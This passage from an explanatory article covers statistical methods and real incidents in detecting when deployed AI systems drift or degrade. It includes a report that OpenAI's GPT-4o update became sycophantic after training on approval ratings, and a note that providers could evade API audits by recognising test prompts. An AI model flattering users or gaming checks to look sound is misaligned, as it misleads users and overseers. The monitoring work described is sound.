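The rule also ignores sample size. The review cites a proof that a rescaled PSI approximately follows the chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed, so a team can calculate a limit for its own samples. With two categories and 10,000 conversations in each period, chance would push the PSI above 0.0008 only 5% of the time, so the doubling would stand out. But with ten categories and 100 conversations in each period, chance would produce an average PSI of about 0.18. If a category is empty in one period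 but not in the other, the PSI becomes infinite.

A team can only count categories that it has already defined. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this limitation because it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar texts and a low value to different ones:

MMD² = (average kernel value within sample A) + (average within sample B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

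If nothing has changed, a text from A resembles texts from B as much as it resembles others from A, so the estimated MMD is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to agents' choices of tools, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical choices on the same type of task and 0 otherwise. For one type of task, MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in each tool's share of the choices. If an agent used to choose a search engine 60% of the time and a calculator 40%, and now chooses each half the time, MMD² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

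The kernel determines which changes the test finds easily. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which uses the MMD to check which model a provider is really serving, warns that kernels that can detect any difference may need very large samples. A simpler kernel, which counts mismatches between two outputs position by position, worked well for common alterations such as compressing or fine-tuning a model.

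To estimate how large an MMD could arise by chance, a team can pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If only 1% of the random splits give a higher value than the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents ProxyDrift, which uses random permutations to calibrate a different drift score in a service with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift works from structured descriptions of the queries, so analysts do not need the text. Researchers also look for new jailbreaks by running two-sample tests on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

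### Cumulative sum charts

A team that checks a rate every day needs a rule designed for a continuing stream of readings. The oldest such rule is the Shewhart control chart, from factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. It raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the baseline. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the chart can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier readings.

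The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here z(t) is the number of standard deviations by which day t's rate exceeds the baseline, and k is an allowance subtracted every day. In normal operation z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum down. The zero in the formula keeps the sum from going negative, so a run of good days can't hide a later problem. If the average of z rises above k and stays there, the sum climbs. Teams usually set k to half the shift they want to detect.

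Suppose the flag rate rises permanently by one standard deviation, from 2.0% to 2.14%. The three-sigma limit is 2.42%, still two standard deviations above the new average. About 2.3% of days will cross it, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.023, or about 44 days. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM gains 0.5 a day on average, so it takes about 10 days to reach the alarm threshold of 5. In the following made-up run, the CUSUM raises an alarm although no single day comes close to 2.42%.

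| Day after the rise | Flag rate | z | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.04% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.20% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.13% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.97% | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.29% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.17% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 2.08% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.24% | 1.7 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives standard values for the average run length, which is the average time to an alarm. These values agree with both estimates.

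| Flag rate | Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit, days | CUSUM, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% (false alarm) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 2.07% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 2.14% | 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2.28% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.42% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

In this example, the CUSUM detects the small rise in a quarter of the time and has fewer false alarms. These values are for charts that detect both rises and falls. If the team monitors only for rises, the average time to a false alarm roughly doubles, to about 740 days for the daily limit and 930 for the CUSUM. The daily limit detects large jumps faster, so teams often run both.

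The waits are averages, and individual waits vary widely. The three-sigma limit would have about a one in ten chance of raising no alarm in the first 100 days after the rise.

The figures in the table also hold only if the team knows the baseline exactly. A baseline estimated from 16 days is typically off by a quarter of the daily standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that amount, normal days look slightly high on average, and the CUSUM's average time to a false alarm falls from 465 days to 139, according to the finer table in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*.

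Dependence between conversations can be a bigger problem. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops, so the records are rarely independent. If flagged conversations reached the sample in groups of four, for example because one user repeated a request, the true standard deviation would be 0.28 points instead of 0.14. A limit meant to be three sigma would then be only 1.5 sigma and would produce a false alarm about once a week. Estimating the variation from records of ordinary days is safer than using the formula, although limits set this way can still fail on real chat traffic.

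### The least possible delay

A better chart could shorten these delays only so far. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how quickly a test can distinguish two known states when the data arrive one observation at a time. If the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most α, the expected number of observations needed to detect the changed state is about

ln(1/α) / KL(changed‖normal).

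Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can beat this figure on average and extend the result to cases where the two states are known only roughly. Their proof assumes independent observations.

For a rise in the flag rate from 2.0% to 2.14%, the KL divergence is about 0.000049 per conversation. With α at 1%, ln(100) is 4.6, so detection takes about 94,000 conversations, or a little over nine days at 10,000 a day and less than one day at 100,000 a day. Reducing α to 0.1% adds only 47,000 conversations, because the logarithm grows slowly. The size of the change matters much more. Halving a small change roughly quadruples the delay, while a doubling of the flag rate from 2% to 4% would take only about 580 conversations to detect.

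A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm, so α does not apply to it directly. Halme and Koivunen explain that the corresponding estimate of detection delay replaces 1/α with the average time to a false alarm. For the chart that detects only rises, that time is 930 days, so the estimated delay is ln(930)/0.5, or about 14 days. The actual average is 10.4 days, because the estimate is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare.

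### Daily checks without extra false alarms

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If a team repeats it every day and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this with scores from a judge model. A rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such streams on a second dataset.

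Test martingales solve this problem by treating the data as a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the flag rate has risen to 2.14%. Every flagged conversation multiplies the money by 2.14/2.00 = 1.07, and every other conversation multiplies it by 97.86/98.00 = 0.9986. While the true rate is 2.0%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.02 × 1.07 + 0.98 × 0.9986), so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. If the team sets its alarm at 100 units, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however often anyone looks.

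A day with 200 flags multiplies the money by about 0.62, and a day with 214 flags multiplies it by about 1.63. If the flag rate stays at 2.14%, the money typically passes 100 units in a little over nine days, which agrees with Wald's result.

Li's version does not require the team to specify the new rate in advance, because it adjusts the size of each bet to the earlier data. It raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, with a limit calibrated on separate unchanged streams. Its false-alarm rate was 8%. When a newer model silently replaced the judge, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of streams, compared with 97% for the betting test. On the second dataset, Page–Hinkley detected it in 40% of streams and the betting test in 83%.

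A single long-running bet is slow to detect a change that comes late. During 100 normal days the money would shrink to almost nothing, and after a rise to 2.14% it would need roughly another 100 days to get back to one unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting a new bet at every step and either adding the bets together or following the most successful one. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 follows the most successful bet on a one-sigma shift, on a logarithmic scale.

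Restarting weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will usually come eventually. With an alarm level of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A steps. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. With daily steps and A = 1,000, that chance is at most 3% in the first 30 days. A team can restore the lifetime guarantee by placing smaller stakes on later bets, but it will then detect late changes more slowly.

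With enough data, any of these methods will detect differences too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) therefore includes a tolerance. Its test sends each prompt to the old and the new model, scores both answers and uses betting to test whether the scores differ by more than the team has decided to accept.

### Many slices at once

An overall rate can hide a fault in one language or product, so teams also test slices of the traffic separately. If a team tests 1,000 slices every day at a 1% significance level and nothing has changed, it should expect about ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year.

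The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 slices below 10%, a team would test each slice at the 0.01% level. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the correction with two-proportion tests to compare the topics that light and heavy users of Copilot and other chatbots discuss.

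False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team calculates each slice's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × q/1,000, where q is the expected share of false alarms the team will accept. It then raises alarms for the first r slices. If 20 of the 1,000 slices have changed, each by four standard deviations, the three methods would give roughly these results.

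| Method | Changed slices found, of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% level for every slice | 19 | 10 |
| False-discovery control at 10% | 17 | 2 |
| Bonferroni correction at 10% | 12 | 0.1 |

False-discovery control detects most of the real changes that Bonferroni misses, but the team has to accept investigating some false alarms. It helps little when only one slice has changed, because the smallest p-value has to meet the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

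Repeating the tests every day makes false discoveries harder to limit. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a monitor that will eventually raise an alarm even without a change cannot limit the false-discovery rate at every time a team might choose to act. If no slice ever changes and the team acts on the first alarm, all of its discoveries are false. The paper proposes a limit on the false-discovery rate that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For a rate of at most 5% over 400 days, the team would set the daily error level at 0.05/400. The paper's procedure lowers the alarm threshold when several slices show strong evidence together.

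Testing many slices delays detection. With a Bonferroni correction, each of 1,000 slices needs 1,000 times as much evidence to raise an alarm as a single chart would. For a one-sigma shift, that adds about 14 days (ln(1,000)/0.5). If 20 slices change together, the procedure of Dandapanthula and Ramdas reduces the extra delay to about 8 days.

Smaller slices also contain less data. If the provider divided its 10,000 sampled conversations equally among 1,000 slices, each would get ten a day. Detecting a doubling of the flag rate in one slice, with a 1% chance of a false alarm across all of them, would take about 1,450 conversations, or 145 days. But pooling all the slices can hide a change in one of them. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell in only one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected the drop, while a test on the pooled scores never did with the same amount of grading. A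 provider that wants to monitor small slices therefore has to sample them more heavily than the rest of its traffic.

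## How does a provider find out that a deployed AI system has got worse?

A statistical alarm shows that a rate has changed, but not why, or whether the system has got worse. Four kinds of change can set off the same alarm. Users may bring new kinds of task. The provider may install new model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Engineers may alter the serving software or the chips that run the model. Somebody may also change the system prompt or another setting without changing the model itself. In 2025 the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered system prompts on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

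New user behaviour can look like a decline in the system. In autumn 2025, public complaints grew about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large fault. More and more sessions had become so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary to make room, and tests confirmed that its work got worse with each summary. Users were also connecting more tools. The team did find some small faults. Older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

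### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model can also give different answers without having lost any ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, coding, medical questions and other tasks. In the result that made headlines, GPT-4 identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

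AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the test contained only primes. The score collapsed because the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". According to the essay, all the versions were equally bad at the task. A revised version of the study also covers composite numbers and reports 84% accuracy for GPT-4 in March. A model that always gave the same answer could reach 84% only if 84% of the numbers were of one kind, so the March version may have had some real ability.

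A flipped guess still breaks any software that relied on the old one, but a new prompt may fix it. To tell a flipped guess from a real decline, a test needs some questions for which the old guess is correct and some for which the new one is. The team also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated their questions, the same version gave different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

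### Signals of a decline

Providers can draw on five main signals, each of which misses some faults.

| Signal | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts, run on a schedule | The inputs stay the same, so new user habits cannot explain a fall | Any situation the prompts do not cover |
| Graded samples of live conversations | They include the tasks that people bring now | The cause, since tasks may be harder or the grader may have changed |
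| Retries, interruptions and abandoned tasks | They arrive quickly and need no grader | Wrong answers that users accept |
| Tool errors | They reveal malformed calls at once | Valid calls that do the wrong thing |
| Ratings and written reports | They can describe faults that nobody expected | Faults that users do not notice, or like |

A team can narrow down the cause by running the same test prompts at several points in the system. If scores fall in the finished product but hold steady when the prompts go straight to the model through its API, the fault is probably in the product's system prompt, settings or agent software. If scores fall on only one type of chip, the serving software or hardware is the more likely cause. If scores hold steady everywhere but graded conversations get worse, either users' tasks have become harder or the test prompts don't cover the situation in which the system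 is failing.

The Codex team combined several signals. It trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on the software version, time of day, hardware and other features of their requests. These models partly supported the test results on older hardware, and the team then withdrew that hardware. The team also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer. It was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

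Feedback is weakest when no person is watching the system's output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline the drop may stay hidden until three tasks later.

### Dilution across slices

Suppose a fault doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, but only in 5% of the traffic. The overall rate becomes

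0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 2.1%.

In a sample of 10,000 conversations a day, this rise of 0.1 percentage points is only 0.7 standard deviations. But the affected slice contains 500 of those conversations, and its failures go from about 10 a day to 20, a rise of 3.2 standard deviations. If a fault affects a fraction f of the traffic, the pooled data take about 1/f times as long as the slice's own data to provide equally strong evidence, which here means 20 days instead of one.

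The team first has to find the right slice of the logs, and the more slices it tests, the stricter its limits must be to avoid false alarms. The logs also have to include the property that defines the slice. In Anthropic's two best-documented cases, these properties included the group of servers that handled a request and the time since the user's last message.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

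Three bugs in the serving system made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the following dates and figures.

| Fault | Dates | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A misconfiguration made unsuitable words and characters too probable | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no published share |
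| A compiler fault could discard the most probable next token | 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no published share |

The first bug affected few requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing that sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as before. Misrouting was rare on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

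The second bug caused visible symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic first announced that the quality of Opus 4.1's output had been degraded for 56.5 hours. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison called the notice unusual because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

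The third bug affected how models choose tokens. A model calculates a probability for every candidate token and picks at random among the likelier ones. Anthropic spreads this calculation over several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different chips could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and deleted the workaround, believing they had removed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain combinations of model configuration and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, and switching on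 debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic was already using benchmarks, spot checks and "canary" groups, small groups that receive a change first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a task, and the evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

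The problem was probably hard to detect partly because only a small share of requests were misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how much the misrouting raised the failure rate. If it had doubled the rate for affected requests from 2% to 4%, the overall rate in early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, would have been 2.016%. Even if 16% of requests had been misrouted for a whole day, the overall rate would have been 2.32%, which is 2.3 standard deviations above normal in a daily sample of 10,000.

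Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment.

### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users again complained for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. The model weights and the API had not changed this time.

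On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks but made waits much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind it.

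The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made previous edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude no longer had a record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing cached text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

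The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Some users routinely work in conditions that testers rarely encounter. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of these idle sessions open at once and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

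On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

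Anthropic had begun investigating reports in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither the evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were testing new features on a different build from the public one, so Anthropic promised that more of them would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt.

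### Audits by users

Users can analyse their own logs, and in this case some did so before Anthropic published an explanation. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 Claude Code session files. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, though Claude wrote it.

| Measure | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
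| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 11.4 |

These measures need no judge model, and a provider could calculate them for all its users. They are less useful for finding the cause. The audit attributed the decline to reduced reasoning, partly because reasoning text had vanished from the logs in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that only the program's display had changed. He pointed instead to the lower effort setting and to the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, when the length of reasoning began to vary automatically. Because the new weights and the automatic reasoning length arrived together, one user's logs cannot separate their effects.

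The user had also gone from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running between five and more than ten in early March. The baseline was unstable too, since the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before any of the changes that Cherny named. The audit was good evidence that something had changed for this user, but weak evidence of the cause.

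### Tests of model APIs

Researchers have also developed ways to check from outside whether an API still serves the same model, which the model's name does not guarantee. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

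The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely each of the model's top candidates for the next token was. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities in successive batches of 24 requests. Changing a model's weights usually shifts these averages slightly, even if the new training is unrelated to the prompt. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test with 100 algebra questions.

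The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, almost all of which served models with openly published weights. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of real changes, and the providers they asked either did not reply or declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

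The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, then at temperature T the first is e^(d/T) times as likely as the second. With a perfect tie, each appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, a change in d of only 0.05 from a tie makes one token about 148 times as likely as the other, so the second almost disappears. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

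Some resellers swap models to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial "shadow" APIs and found one that sold access to GPT-5 but appeared to answer with GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. An overly sensitive test for swapped models can flag honest providers, because many add their own system prompts. In experiments with added prompts, *AgentProv*, which compares the tools that models choose, wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, while two text-based tests did so in 67% and 53%.

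A provider could also send only a tenth of its requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. It first adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as temperature, and then counts the replies that remain extremely surprising. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and its false-alarm rate on honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. Two earlier tests, recalibrated to tolerate honest providers' settings, detected none of the substitution in the setups where they were compared. But API-TAIL failed completely in one of the 16 setups, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer.

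Providers could evade these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A test that sends only the letter "x" every hour does not meet this requirement.

Outside tests would have done little to detect Anthropic's faults. In early August 2025, a test that sent Sonnet 4 one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once in five days, and averaging the results over 24 requests would have made even that one harder to notice. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so a test of the API would not have found them.

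### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A provider can have the right evidence and give it too little weight. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it.

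The standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users while others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the test results over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

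The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had used the same kind of ratings as a new reward in training. Training that rewards approval can produce a model that flatters users, who then rate it highly. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

OpenAI took two days after the full release to recognise the problem from feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the old model the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

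### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a provider gives a change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and then extends the change step by step. For any change that might make its models less capable, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" that leave time for problems to appear. The main advantage of a staged rollout is that both groups use the system at the same time, so a holiday, a news event or a general shift towards harder tasks affects both and cannot explain a difference between them.

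But the comparison needs enough time. If a provider grades 10,000 conversations a day from each group, the fault in the dilution example would take about 35 days to produce a difference of three standard deviations overall, but about three days in the affected slice alone. A one-week soak period would therefore be long enough only if the team checks the affected slice.

Some faults stay small until a later change makes them worse. The misrouting of August 2025 affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before a load-balancing change made it much worse. A staged rollout of the original change might have shown nothing alarming, so routine infrastructure work needs the same treatment as a new model. As a safeguard, providers can keep a small group of users on the old system for several weeks after a rollout, but this is expensive and unsuitable for urgent security fixes.

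Staged rollouts can make faults harder to find. Engineers usually control them with feature flags, which turn a change on for only some users. With 10 independent on/off flags, there are 1,024 possible versions of the product, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. One of the experiments that hid Anthropic's reasoning bug was a change turned on only for the company's own staff. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 flags and started to remove 80 more. If a provider records the state of every flag with each request, analysts can at least treat each flag as a slice and test it separately.

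## How is a change in the hallucination rate measured after a model update?

Logs record failed tool calls as errors but don't mark false answers, so a provider has to check a sample of answers from each version to find out whether an update has made a model hallucinate more often. The result depends on which proportion the provider uses as the hallucination rate and on how often the checker is wrong.

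### Rates per question, per attempt and per claim

The simplest measure is the share of questions that get a false answer. This share falls if the model knows more, but also if it declines to answer more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests published at its release, includes a comparison between models that reverses when only the questions they attempted count. OpenAI tested several models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The last two columns below assume that a model declined every question for which it gave neither a correct nor a false answer.

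| Model | Correct | False | Declined | False, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |

The nano model gave fewer false answers than gpt-5-main because it declined more than half of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. The error rate across all questions measures how often users get a false answer, and the rate across attempted questions measures how far users can trust the answers they get. A provider that publishes either rate should also publish the share of questions declined.

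Long answers contain many claims, so a provider can also calculate the share of claims that are false. If each of n claims is false with probability e, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For ten claims and an error rate of 2%, this is 18%. An update that cut the error rate to 1.5% but lengthened answers to 13 claims would leave the share at 18%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect. The new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

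### From a prompt to a verdict

The provider first draws prompts at random from live traffic or stored conversations. A language model can then split each answer into claims. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on public sets of open-ended questions, its earlier model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 received these claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. The provider needs a fixed rule for counting the unsure claims, because leaving them out may hide some of a new model's errors if it makes more obscure claims.

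Web search does not help to check claims about a company's private information. If a shop's agent tells a customer that refunds are available for 30 days, the judge has to compare this with the policy document in the trace. This comparison shows only whether the document supports the answer, so a false answer based on an outdated policy would pass.

Finally, people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. For GPT-5, people independently assessed claims the judge had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did, so human labels are an imperfect standard too. This check also cannot reveal claims the judge failed to extract, and a single agreement figure does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes.

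### Correction for an imperfect judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of false answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags four in five false answers, but also one in twenty sound answers. Since most answers are sound, the wrong flags can outnumber the right ones.

| | Old version | New version |
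|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False answers | 400 | 600 |
| False answers flagged | 320 | 480 |
| Sound answers flagged | 480 | 470 |
| Observed rate | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The provider sees only the observed rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the relationship behind this table:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

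Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the old version, the corrected rate is (0.080 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.030/0.75, or 4.0%. For the new version, it is 0.045/0.75, or 6.0%. False answers have become 50% more common, although the observed rate has risen by less than 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires a judge that does better than random guessing.

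The judge's mistakes also increase the number of answers that the provider has to grade. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.080 × 0.920 + 0.095 × 0.905) / 0.015² ≈ 5,600 graded answers.

With a perfect judge, the provider could detect the same rise, from 4.0% to 6.0%, with about 1,900.

The provider has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. With 5,600 graded answers and human labels for 500 false and 500 sound ones, the 95% interval around the old version's 4.0% would be about ±2.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that width comes from the estimate of specificity, so the provider should spend most of its labelling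 budget on sound answers. With 5,000 labelled sound answers instead of 500, the interval would shrink to about ±1.2 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

The change in the hallucination rate between versions is easier to estimate than either version's rate if the judge has the same error rates on both. The true change is then the observed change divided by 0.75, which is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. An error in the specificity estimate therefore affects only the divisor.

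### Judges that err more on one model

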